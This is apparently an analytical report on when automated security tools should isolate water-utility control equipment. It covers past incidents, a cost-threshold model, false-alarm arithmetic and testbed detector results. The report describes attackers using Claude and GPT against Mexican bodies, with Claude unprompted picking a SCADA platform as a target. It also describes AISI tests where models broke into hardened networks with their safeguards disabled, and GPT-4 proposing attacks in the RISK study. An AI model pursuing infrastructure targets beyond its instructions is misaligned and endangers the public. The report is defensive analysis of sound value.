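| Utility | Done by the attackers | Added by the response | Possibly prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | The well and plant stopped | Perhaps part of the outage; at least a week of on-site running | A second intrusion |
| Plymouth | No contact with 14 lift stations and two towers | Manual running of the remaining sites | Sewage in basements |
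| Coweta County | Brief loss of contact with PLCs | Manual running | Changes to valves |
| Clayton County | Perhaps a failed pump station and three hours of low pressure | None reported | A longer loss of pressure |
| Maple Plain | Some automated controls disrupted | A two-day local emergency | An interruption in supply |

Much of what appears in the last column resulted from crews' work rather than from disconnection. For example, unplugging Plymouth's modems kept the intruders out but did not move any sewage.

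### Would an automatic rule have helped in July?

A rule at the modem that dropped connections from unfamiliar addresses could have stopped the attackers before they changed anything. The FBI and EPA recommend this as a permanent setting, and it doesn't need AI. Its main drawback is that an engineer connecting from a new address can't get in until someone adds that address to the list.

A rule triggered by lost contact would have acted too late, because the PLC had already dropped off the network. Blocking its link would only have hindered the staff trying to reconnect it. A detector inside the plant might have missed the intrusion, since traffic from the internet to a modem at a lift station doesn't have to pass through the plant's switches.

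The riskiest design would cut off all similar sites as soon as the first was lost. Plymouth did roughly this by hand, with crews already working on the problem. Software could have done it at 12:31 a.m., before anyone was on the road, leaving the city unable to monitor either healthy or compromised stations. The consequences would have depended on whether each station's pumps still ran from a local float switch.

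### Boil-water notices and lost links

Official statements don't support SC Media's claim that the Minnesota attacks reportedly prompted boil-water notices. FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* reports that the state health department knew of no municipality asking residents to change their drinking water use. The department's statement leaves out Braham's brief request to save water, which the city had already lifted. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026) reports that, according to Minnesota's IT agency, no such requests were active as of that Thursday, and "impacted" meant confirmed malicious activity, not necessarily disrupted service.

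CISA was describing the whole country when it wrote that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. Clayton County's notice fits that description. The authority had to issue it because pressure had dropped, WSB-TV explains, and tests the next day showed that the water was safe. Some of the confusion may also come from a boil-water notice that Maple Plain issued on 11 July, two weeks before the attack.

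Maple Plain's notice followed a loss of water pressure unrelated to hacking. City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes the loss to a failed radio link between the water tower and the treatment plant, and to disabled alarms that should have signaled the failure. When attackers disrupted some of the city's automated controls on 27 July, staff used their contingency procedures and the water supply continued without interruption, according to City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26* (2026).

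The attack may have disabled different equipment from the radio fault, and the city had made some repairs between the two incidents. Still, the incidents suggest that losing a link does far less harm when people know about it at once. A security tool that cuts a link therefore needs to alert the water operators as well as the security staff, through a channel that doesn't use that link.

Blaine, another Minnesota city, had a similar failure in 2017 without losing a link. The software that should have warned staff of a low water level in a tower wasn't working, and the city learned of the outage from residents. CBS News' *City Officials Still Investigating Blaine Water Outage* reports that workers turned on every well and opened connections to two neighbouring cities about an hour later. The boil-water alert lasted 24 hours.

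### Two towers that isolated themselves

The closest public example of automatic isolation going wrong also comes from Minnesota, and it involved neither AI nor an attacker. Golden Valley, Crystal and New Hope share a water system. On 13 July 2025 a fault in the computer at Golden Valley's tower stopped the SCADA system from communicating. A valve at each of two towers then closed automatically, cutting the towers off from the pipes, according to City of Golden Valley's *JWC Recaps July 13-14 Water Boil Advisory* (2025). The valves were a built-in safeguard against damage or uncontrolled flow. A third tower, normally the backup, was out of service for repainting.

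Pressure fell, and all three cities had to tell residents to boil their water. Staff opened the valves gradually by hand, because refilling the pipes too quickly can break them. Pressure was back by the time the cities issued the boil-water notice at 8:59 on Sunday morning. The notice stayed in force for nearly 32 hours, until 4:40 p.m. on Monday, while a laboratory tested samples and found no contamination.

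The fault was in a computer, but the closed valves turned it into a loss of pressure. New Hope's mayor said there was no evidence of hacking, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025), so there was no attack to contain. Closing one tower when its communications fail may be sensible if the others stay open, but here the same trigger closed both remaining towers. An AI tool that chose isolation site by site could repeat the mistake unless it checked what else was out of service.

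Such faults are also the usual cause of boil-water notices in Minnesota cities. The state had issued 13 in 2025 by mid-July, and a health official told the Star Tribune that all of them followed a loss of pressure. When a PLC stops communicating, a broken radio is a serious possibility as well as a cyberattack, and a detector that doesn't account for this will raise many false alarms.

### Precautionary shutdowns

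The best-known precautionary shutdown was at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, later told a Senate committee that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10 a.m., little more than an hour after the discovery. They wanted to stop the ransomware from spreading to the OT. CISA and the FBI said a few days later that they had no indication that it had.

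Colonial began to restart the pipeline on 12 May. By then drivers had been panic-buying and many filling stations in the southeast had run dry. The attackers encrypted office systems and took a ransom of about $4.4 million. The fuel shortage came from the company's decision to shut the pipeline down. That decision may have prevented a much longer stoppage, because ransomware in the control system could have halted the pipeline for weeks, but there is no way to check.

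Colonial's decision to stop the pipeline was defensible given what it knew after an hour, but the length of the stoppage is harder to defend. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial hadn't planned adequately for manual shutdown and restart. The regulator said this failure had contributed to the national disruption.

An automatic rule might have done less damage than the managers did. If it had cut the link between the office and control networks, it would have contained the ransomware without stopping a pump, provided that the pipeline could run without the office network. Press reports at the time suggested that the billing system was also down, so Colonial might have struggled to track whose fuel it was delivering. A rule that stopped the pumps would have caused the same shortage sooner.

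St. Paul cut off its offices in this way in July 2025. After detecting an attack, security staff shut down many of the city's networks to stop the spread, while the 911 emergency line kept working, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul cyberattack effects stretch into second week, online systems still down*. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some online services return in St. Paul after cyberattack* (2025) reports that residents could not pay water bills online again until September. A utility can recover from weeks of late bills much more easily than from a loss of water supply.

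An intrusion at the utility that supplies water and drainage to the Monterrey area of Mexico illustrates why the boundary between office and plant networks is worth defending. The unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against several Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises the investigation by the security firms Dragos and Gambit Security. While working through the office network, Claude identified a SCADA and industrial gateway platform as a potentially critical target without direction from the attacker, and looked for a way to reach it.

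The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised any OT. The attacker used the models to write and refine tools almost in real time, including a 17,000-line program for stealing credentials and moving between machines, but the models produced no new ways to attack control equipment. Dragos concludes that AI can shorten the time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant.

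This is a fair argument for fast automatic isolation at the boundary, where it usually disrupts operations least, but a weaker one for automatically isolating PLCs, because the attacker in Monterrey never reached one. WaterWorld's summary leaves out what stopped the attempt, so we can't tell from this case whether automation would have worked better than ordinary network separation.

### Alarms with no confirmed attack

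In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that hackers had entered the SCADA system of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, and burned out a pump. The centre's main evidence was a login from a Russian IP address five months earlier. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security investigated and found no evidence of an intrusion. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He told *Wired* that he had been on a family holiday in Russia when the district asked him to look at some data. His username was in the log beside the IP address, but nobody had called him before the story spread.

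A rule that blocked foreign logins would have stopped Mimlitz in June, with little harm beyond a delayed answer to the district's question. It would not have saved the pump, which failed months later for other reasons. A stricter rule that isolated the pump's controller after matching the old login to the new fault would have taken working equipment out of service because of a coincidence. One telephone call resolved the question, and a tool could recommend such a call before any stronger action.

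The Oldsmar case is less settled. According to the first official account, carried by Connecticut Public (2021), an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move by itself on 5 February 2021. Someone raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in small amounts to control acidity, by a factor of about 100. The operator quickly reversed the change and no harm followed, but officials called the incident a hack.

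Two years later, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Oldsmar's former city manager said the employee had probably made the change by accident. That is one official's recollection, and the FBI's statement is consistent with either an intrusion or an accident.

Automatic isolation could have made things worse here. Suppose a tool had cut off the operator's workstation because of a suspicious remote session. Acting before the setting changed would have stopped any intruder, but acting a few seconds later would only have made the dangerous setting harder to undo. A maximum dose programmed into the PLC would have prevented a dangerous dose in either case, whether the change was an attack or an operator's mistake.

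### Harm from security and maintenance software

Software that defenders install can also stop a plant by itself. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer shared data with the plant's control system, and when it restarted, it reset the data on both. According to press reports that June, safety equipment treated the missing values as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the unit down. The unit was off for about 48 hours.

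The automatic shutdown was correct given the data received. The mistake was assuming that a restart on the business side would affect only the business side. Containment tools that reset machines rely on the same assumption whenever one of those machines exchanges data with a controller.

Even scanning or testing a network can disrupt the equipment on it. NIST's guide to OT security describes a robotic arm, about nine feet long and on standby, that swung through 180 degrees during a ping sweep. In a ping sweep, a computer sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones answer. A similar sweep at a chip factory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third incident, a consultant testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the SCADA system and locked it up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

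These incidents are old, and newer controllers generally cope better with unexpected traffic, but many water utilities still use older controllers. An AI agent that investigates an alert by scanning the PLCs could therefore cause a fault before it recommends anything, and might then mistake the fault for further evidence of an attack. Passive monitoring avoids this because it only copies traffic.

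On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protection software. The update made the program look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time.

A PLC wouldn't run CrowdStrike's software, but a Windows operator screen might. Operators at a plant with the software on its screens could have lost their view of the process while pumps and chemical feeds kept running. A false alarm usually affects one utility, but a bad update to a widely used response tool could isolate equipment at hundreds in the same hour, when neighbouring utilities and contractors would be too busy to help.

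### Why the public record is uneven

No AI tool isolated a utility's equipment in any of these incidents. Golden Valley's valves come closest, but they followed a fixed rule. The incidents provide little evidence about how safe such tools are, because few water utilities are likely to have given AI that much authority over their controllers so far. Some of the work is also at an early stage. McLaughlin describes a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that is training AI agents to defend water systems against attackers in real time.

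A case could also have happened without anyone outside the utility hearing of it. Coweta County didn't tell the FBI, EPA or the state about its intrusion. "Since there were no incidents, we didn't report anything," its chief executive said. Only four of the 30 or more Minnesota systems had identified themselves when FOX 9 reported on the attacks. Clayton County first announced a failed pump station and disclosed the possible cyberattack a week later. A utility whose security software wrongly cut off a PLC could truthfully call the result a communications failure, and would have little reason to say more.

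Published cases probably overstate how often isolation goes badly, because isolations that work without trouble rarely make the news. But needless isolations that only keep a crew up for a night don't make the news either, and they could be common. Incident reports can show how isolation causes harm, but estimating how often it does would require a count of all the isolations that utilities carry out.

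The first account of an incident also tends to keep circulating after it has been corrected. WSB-TV's 2026 report on Coweta County still said that hackers appeared to have changed the chemical setting at Oldsmar, and it did not mention the FBI's doubts. If a model is trained on news stories and incident summaries, its training data probably contains the first account of Oldsmar many more times than the corrected one.

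## When isolation is worth its cost

Nobody has counted how often isolation does more harm than good, but a utility can still work out how sure of an attack it needs to be before a given action is worthwhile. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the attack is real
- L, the harm to expect from a real attack if nobody responds
- r, the share of that harm that isolation would prevent
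- K, the harm to expect from the isolation itself, such as overtime, lost production or low tanks

If staff do nothing, the expected harm is pL. If they isolate, it is p(1 − r)L + K, because some of the attack's harm still occurs and they pay K whether or not there was an attack. Isolation is therefore better when p(1 − r)L + K < pL, which simplifies to:

p × r × L > K

The threshold for p is K ÷ (rL). The table applies it to three actions with invented figures, taking L as $1,000,000 and r as 0.8.

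| Action | K | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| End a vendor's remote session | $1,000 | 0.125 per cent |
| Cut the office–plant link | $20,000 | 2.5 per cent |
| Stop the plant | $500,000 | 62.5 per cent |

On these figures, a 1 per cent chance of an attack could justify ending a session, but even a chance above 50 per cent might not justify stopping the plant.

The thresholds compare each action only with doing nothing. If all three actions prevented 80 per cent of the harm, staff should always end the session, because that costs least. A stronger action is worth its extra cost only if it prevents enough additional harm. Suppose ending the session prevents 30 per cent of the harm and cutting the office link prevents 80 per cent. Cutting the link then saves a further $500,000 in a real attack and costs a further $19,000, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 3.8 per cent. If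 stopping the plant prevented 95 per cent, it would save at most another $150,000 and cost another $480,000, so it wouldn't be worth doing even in a confirmed attack.

K also changes from hour to hour. The $500,000 for stopping the plant might be $20,000 for crews plus an 8 per cent chance of a pressure loss that costs $6 million. If the tanks are full and the chance is only 1 per cent, K falls to $80,000 and the threshold to 10 per cent. A tool needs the tank levels to make this adjustment. Le and Stadler's reset rule, which has the same form as the threshold rule, doesn't use them.

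### What one alert is worth

The quantity p is the hardest of the four to judge, because attacks are rare and even a good detector produces many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a utility suffers one 60-minute attack in two years. Its detector checks the traffic once a minute, flags 90 per cent of the minutes in which an attack is under way, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Two years contain 1,051,200 minutes, so the detector produces about 54 true alerts and 1,051 false ones. The chance that any one alert is true is 54 in 1,105, or about 4.9 per cent. By the thresholds above, that is high enough to justify ending a session or cutting the office link, but far too low to justify stopping the plant.

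Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is. If a medical test is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

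Axelsson then imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every attack record and wrongly flagged only one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance more than its ability to catch attacks does.

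In the water example too, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more of the attack. A detector that caught every minute of the attack would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 4.9 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 34 per cent. To reach the 62.5 per cent needed to justify stopping the plant, the detector could flag no more than about one normal minute in 32,000.

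Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective, and those in the water example are invented. A utility could replace the two error rates with measurements from a testbed or its own network. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate. If the utility suffers one attack in twenty years, the 4.9 per cent drops to 0.5 per cent, which no longer justifies cutting the office link.

Axelsson also expected a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all, even when there is time to check each one. The water detector would produce about ten false alarms a week.

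### Counting attacks instead of alerts

The 4.9 per cent is misleading because all 54 true alerts come from the same attack, and staff can stop an attack only once. If a tool cut the office link at every alert, the false alarms alone would cost about $21 million over the two years, while preventing only $800,000 of harm. Ending a session at each alert instead would still cost over $1 million.

The relevant probability is that the first alert after a quiet spell is real. Over two years, the real attack produces one such alert, and the false alarms, if scattered, produce roughly a thousand. The probability is therefore about 0.1 per cent, which is below all three thresholds.

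How much a repeated alert raises p depends on whether false alarms are independent of each other. They usually are not, because their causes tend to last. A failing radio or a contractor's new laptop can set off the same alert minute after minute. If a false alarm has an even chance of repeating, a second alert one minute after the first raises p only to about 0.17 per cent, just enough to justify ending a session. If false alarms were independent, the second alert would raise p to about 46 per cent, and a third would raise it above 99. A tool that assumes independence can therefore report a near-certain attack when the cause is a loose cable.

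A different kind of evidence, such as a login at an odd hour or a pump that starts without a command, is more useful than another alert of the same kind. Knowing what usually causes false alarms also helps. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as true positives.

### When to wait

The threshold rule assumes that staff must decide now. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) instead proposes policies built around a waiting time. Like Axelsson, it starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

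Suppose staff estimate from the evidence that p is 20 per cent, and K for isolating a controller is $100,000. The threshold is 12.5 per cent, so under the rule they should isolate it. Isolating at once gains an average of 0.2 × $800,000 − $100,000, or $60,000. Staff could instead spend ten minutes phoning the contractor whose login caused the alert. If the call always establishes whether the attack is real, and the delay lowers r from 0.8 to 0.7, staff isolate only when there is an attack. The average gain is then 0.2 × ($700,000 − $100,000), or $120,000.

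Waiting is twice as good here because it avoids an 80 per cent chance of cutting off a healthy controller. It remains better as long as the delay leaves r above 0.4. If the attacker can do most of the damage in ten minutes, staff should isolate first and phone afterwards. Waiting is also less attractive when the call gives a less reliable answer, and real calls don't always settle the question.

### Harm to health

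The costs so far have been in dollars, but some of the harm is to people's health. That harm can be converted to dollars, as US agencies do when they put a value on preventing a death to assess regulations. A utility may still not want software to trade a small risk of illness against overtime pay, particularly since the customers who bear the risk don't save the money. A 1 per cent chance of a $10 million disaster also has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000, but few water managers would consider the two equivalent.

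One way round this is to rule out any action that could let undisinfected water leave the plant, and apply the threshold only to the remaining actions. This fits NIST's position that no security measure may impair safety. The approach doesn't work when every option carries a health risk. If an intruder may be changing the chlorine dose and isolation would leave the dose uncorrected, staff have to compare the two risks directly, and a public health engineer is better placed to do that than a security tool.

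### Attackers who want the shutdown

The rule also assumes that p doesn't depend on how the utility responds to alerts. An attacker who knows the rule can trigger alerts on purpose, perhaps by scanning the network noisily, to make the utility isolate its own equipment. The alerts would be genuine, so a better detector wouldn't help. A clever attacker would also wait until K is highest, such as just before the morning peak when the tanks are low.

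*RISK* describes a related case from a commercial fertiliser plant, studied offline using the plant's control programs and 12 days of operating data. In the simulation, an attacker slowly raises a boiler's firing rate from 60 to 80 per cent, and the water level in the steam drum falls but stays within its normal range. Just before the level reaches the alarm point, the attacker starts to close the valve that feeds water to the boiler. The alarm works, the system cuts off the attacker, and the prescribed recovery begins, but the level keeps falling until the protection system shuts the boiler down. The shutdown prevents a worse outcome but interrupts production, which may have been the attacker's only goal.

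When the feared harm is an outage, r for an action that itself causes an outage is close to zero, even if an attack is certain. The threshold from the formula is then very high, or above 100 per cent, in which case the action is never worthwhile. The formula shows this only if someone has estimated r separately for each action and each kind of attack, rather than using a single r of 0.8 for everything, as in the table above.

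### Time to harm

A response helps only if it takes effect before the harm does:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

In the threshold rule, delay lowers r. Suppose a detector takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, a person takes 15 to understand it and agree on a response, and the response takes 5 to carry out. The total of 25 minutes is short compared with the four hours the example hill tank took to overflow, but 5 minutes too long for the sewage wet well that filled in 20. An automatic decision would save up to 15 minutes, but it would help at the wet well only if the action restarted the pumps.

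The time to act includes the time the equipment takes to respond. In *RISK* (September 2026), that delay is enough to make a tank overflow. The tank normally stands at a level of 80, the alarm sounds at 90, and the tank is full at 100. The attacker turns the inflow up to its maximum when the level is just below the alarm point, so the level is already at 96 by the time recovery starts. The inlet valve then takes about 3 seconds to close, while the level rises by 1.5 a second to 100.5.

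The researchers searched for such cases systematically. Their software first extracts the limits, alarms and recovery steps from a plant's control programs and procedures. It then uses records of normal operation to measure how close the process comes to each limit and how quickly recovery steps bring it back. OpenAI's GPT-4 uses this information to propose attacks, specifying which settings to change, when and by how much. The software discards any proposal that breaks the plant's permitted limits and runs the rest on a virtual PLC, a software copy of the controller. Each attack stops as soon as the alarm sounds. An automated agent then carries out the prescribed recovery, and the software checks whether the process returns to a safe state. The researchers repeated the validated attacks on testbeds with real PLCs.

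On three testbeds (a miniature factory, a simulated chemical plant and a simulated water treatment plant), the process was already beyond recovery when the attack was detected in 392 of 517 attacks, or 76 per cent. This happened in 123 of 158 attacks on the water plant. The median margin left in those water cases was 7 seconds, and the longest was 16.

In 222 of the 392 cases, recovery was too slow. In one, an attacker lowered a chemical dose, and about 45 litres of undertreated water passed the dosing point before the alarm. That water reached the next treatment stage in 18 seconds, but the corrected dose needed 25. In the other 170 cases, the recovery step itself broke a limit. For example, flushing a membrane already under high pressure pushed it past its mechanical limit within about 4 seconds.

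The software searched for attacks of this kind, so the 76 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. When the researchers ran attacks from two other generators through the same test, only 7 and 8 per cent were beyond recovery. The testbeds also had no independent safety systems, which many real plants would have. But the automated agent acted without delay. An operator would usually be slower, though they might improvise something that the written procedure lacks.

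In this set-up, the attacker loses access at the instant of detection. No security tool could isolate faster, yet cutting off access made no difference in the 392 cases. Better detectors helped somewhat. One that checks for broken relationships between readings raised the alarm early enough in 28 per cent of those cases, and one based on the physics of the process did so in 20 per cent.

Changes to the plant helped much more. The researchers set earlier alarms, limited how fast equipment could change and added intermediate recovery steps, and the number of unrecoverable cases fell from 392 to 111. Earlier alarms can increase false alarms, and the base-rate calculation shows how quickly those accumulate. Limiting how fast a valve can open doesn't have this drawback.

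### Attackers that use AI

The attacks in *RISK* begin when the intruder can already change plant settings. AI could shorten the earlier stages, in which an intruder works through a network towards the plant, and make them require so few resources that attackers could attempt them constantly. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that defenders working at human speed will struggle against attackers who use AI this way. Forescout sells security products, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the best evidence for it comes from a government body.

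Zero Energy is the hardest of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI attackers. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

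The network belonged to a fictional research company, and its designers had hardened it and left no deliberate way in. The models' only instruction was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research section. They had to find their own route, which involved doing original security research and building or repairing tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI regards the results as a minimum.

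The rapid improvement of AI models at cyber tasks strengthens the argument for isolation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The gains extend beyond office networks. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

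Criminals have started to use such tools too. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks exploit old weaknesses but are faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

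If a water utility's security staff work only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., they are away for 16 hours overnight, which is long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Requiring their approval for isolation would leave the attacker free to work all night.

Zero Energy doesn't show how an attack would go against active defenders, though. The network ran automatic protection on its computers but had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents, so nobody tried to isolate the models and the test provides no estimate of r. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a configuration error let them reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn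 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The runs also took hours. If an attacker needs five hours to cross an office network, there is time to phone an operator at home, provided that a detector picks up the intrusion and someone answers. Once the attacker reaches a PLC, the time to harm depends on pumps, valves and tanks, which AI doesn't speed up. But AI could help an attacker find the sequences that leave no time to recover, much as GPT-4 did in *RISK*.

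As in the Monterrey case, speed is a better reason to automate cutting the connection between office and plant than to automate isolating controllers. Ferguson, too, warns that in OT a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

If attacks become cheaper and therefore more frequent, p also rises. If the utility in the example suffered one attack a month instead of one in two years, the chance that a first alert is real would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 2.2 per cent, almost enough to justify cutting the office link. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, which amounts to lowering K. If practice at running without the office link reduced the cost of cutting it from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.25 per cent, and a tool could reasonably cut the link on the first alert without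 asking anyone. The threshold for stopping the plant would still be 62.5 per cent.

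## Detection and response experiments on water testbeds

Most measured error rates, which could replace the invented ones above, come from two small plants that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Researchers can attack real pumps and valves there without endangering anyone's water, and other teams test their detectors on the published sensor records. Far fewer experiments have tested responses to an attack than have tested detection.

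### The two plants

SWaT, the treatment plant, covers about 90 square metres, according to *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024). Water passes through intake, chemical dosing, fine membrane filters, a unit that removes chlorine with ultraviolet light, and reverse osmosis. A sixth stage stores the treated water and washes the filters. The water then returns to the first tank, so no customers depend on it. Each stage has its own PLC.

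Adepu and colleagues caused an overflow at WADI, the distribution plant, by changing a single reading. The plant's first stage stores raw water. The second lifts the water to elevated tanks, which feed "consumer" tanks on a preset demand pattern, and the third pumps it back to the start.

| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 19 litres a minute | 38 litres a minute |
| Stages | 6 | 3 |
| Sensors and actuators | 51 | 103 |
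| Days of normal running | 7 | 14 |
| Days with attacks | 4 | 2 |
| Attacks | 36 | 15 |

Winnipeg's plant can treat about 15,000 times as much water as the SWaT testbed. Attack counts differ slightly between papers. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 41 attacks for SWaT, probably because it includes some that had no physical effect. Researchers still test new detectors on the records, which date from 2015 and 2017.

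A typical attack combines a false reading with a command. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes attack 30 on SWaT, in which the attackers froze the first tank's level reading at 700 mm and kept its outlet pump running for 20 minutes to drain it. After the attack ended, the plant took a long time to return to its normal cycle. If a detector flags this recovery period, the alert is counted as a false alarm, even though the process is still abnormal. A response tool could mistake the recovery for a continuing attack and keep a controller isolated for longer than necessary.

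Engineers designed the 36 attacks by hand, which was slow, and some of their attempts had no effect. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, 2025) used software to derive 117,960 attack patterns from the same data and ran a sample of them on the plant for a few minutes each. Of the first 15 they list, 11 disturbed the process, for example by overdosing chemicals or steadily raising a tank towards overflow. One had no effect, and the other three would have put the plant in a state it was already in. A detector that catches most of the original 36 has therefore been tested on only a small part of what an attacker could do, even on this plant.

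### Rules from physics

One family of detectors checks whether the readings are physically possible together. The simplest rule is that a tank's level must match the water going in and out:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ tank area

In one SWaT attack, the attackers lowered a tank's level reading by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed that the tank was filling. The mismatch between the level reading and the flow readings is the evidence of an attack. For example, if 2.5 m³/h flows into a tank with an area of 1.5 m² and a closed outlet, the level should rise by about 2.3 mm every 5 seconds, but this attack would make the reading fall by 5 mm.

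Another common rule is that a running pump should pass roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump should pass none. When the attackers switched off a SWaT pump, the standby pump kept the water moving, so the record showed flow while the first pump was off, which violated the rule.

Engineers used to write such rules from the plant's design. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, instead had software find them in the attack-free data. Because meters are noisy, the software measures how far normal readings deviate from each rule and sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of those deviations.

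The team grouped the SWaT record into 35 attacks. Five rules found this way caught 12 of them, and nine rules caught 20. An attack counted as caught if more than 1 per cent of its readings broke a rule. An earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, which Nijsse and colleagues cite, found that rules of this type flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The rules miss attacks on parts of the plant without meters, and changes small enough to pass as normal noise.

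How well the method works depends on the instruments. On WADI, the software found seven rules for pumps and valves but no usable tank balance. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found only three weak balances.

Rules also produce false alarms. With nine rules on SWaT, the worst of ten attack-free stretches had 0.51 per cent of its readings out of tolerance, or about 24 readings in six and a half hours, though neighbouring readings may belong to the same disturbance. But an engineer can see which rule was violated and check the meter, which is harder with a learned model.

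### Learned models

The other family of detectors learns what normal operation looks like. Nijsse and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compresses ten readings from every sensor, taken 5 seconds apart, into 24 numbers. Because it was trained only on normal data, it tends to reconstruct attack data badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is higher than for 99.5 per cent of normal readings.

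By construction, about 0.5 per cent of normal readings trigger an alarm, or about 86 a day at one reading every 5 seconds. Staff could handle that many only if the utility grouped the alarms or waited for several in a row.

Researchers usually report precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* reports both for five models on SWaT. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports that a compact detector flagged 13,387 attack sequences, missed 108, and raised false alarms on 342 of 16,496 normal sequences.

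Neither set of scores is given in false alarms a day, but that rate can be estimated from them. The last two columns below assume one check a minute and, for the first five models, that attacks make up 12 per cent of the test record, as they usually do for SWaT.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Normal readings flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.15% | 2 |
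| LSTM | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.27% | 4 |
| Transformer | 0.969 | 0.949 | 0.41% | 6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.52% | 7 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.952 | 0.901 | 0.62% | 9 |
| Ti-iLSTM | 0.975 | 0.992 | 2.1% | 30 |

Ti-iLSTM has higher precision than the transformer, despite about five times as many false alarms, because attacks make up 45 per cent of its test set and a high base rate raises precision. Even the best model in the table has a false-alarm rate above the 0.1 per cent assumed in the earlier example, where nearly all the alarms were false.

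Detectors would probably do worse at real plants, because SWaT's record of normal operation covers only a week and can't include a year's storms, failed sensors, filter replacements and contractor visits. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in that week, its true average could be as high as three a week (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, assuming false alarms occur independently).

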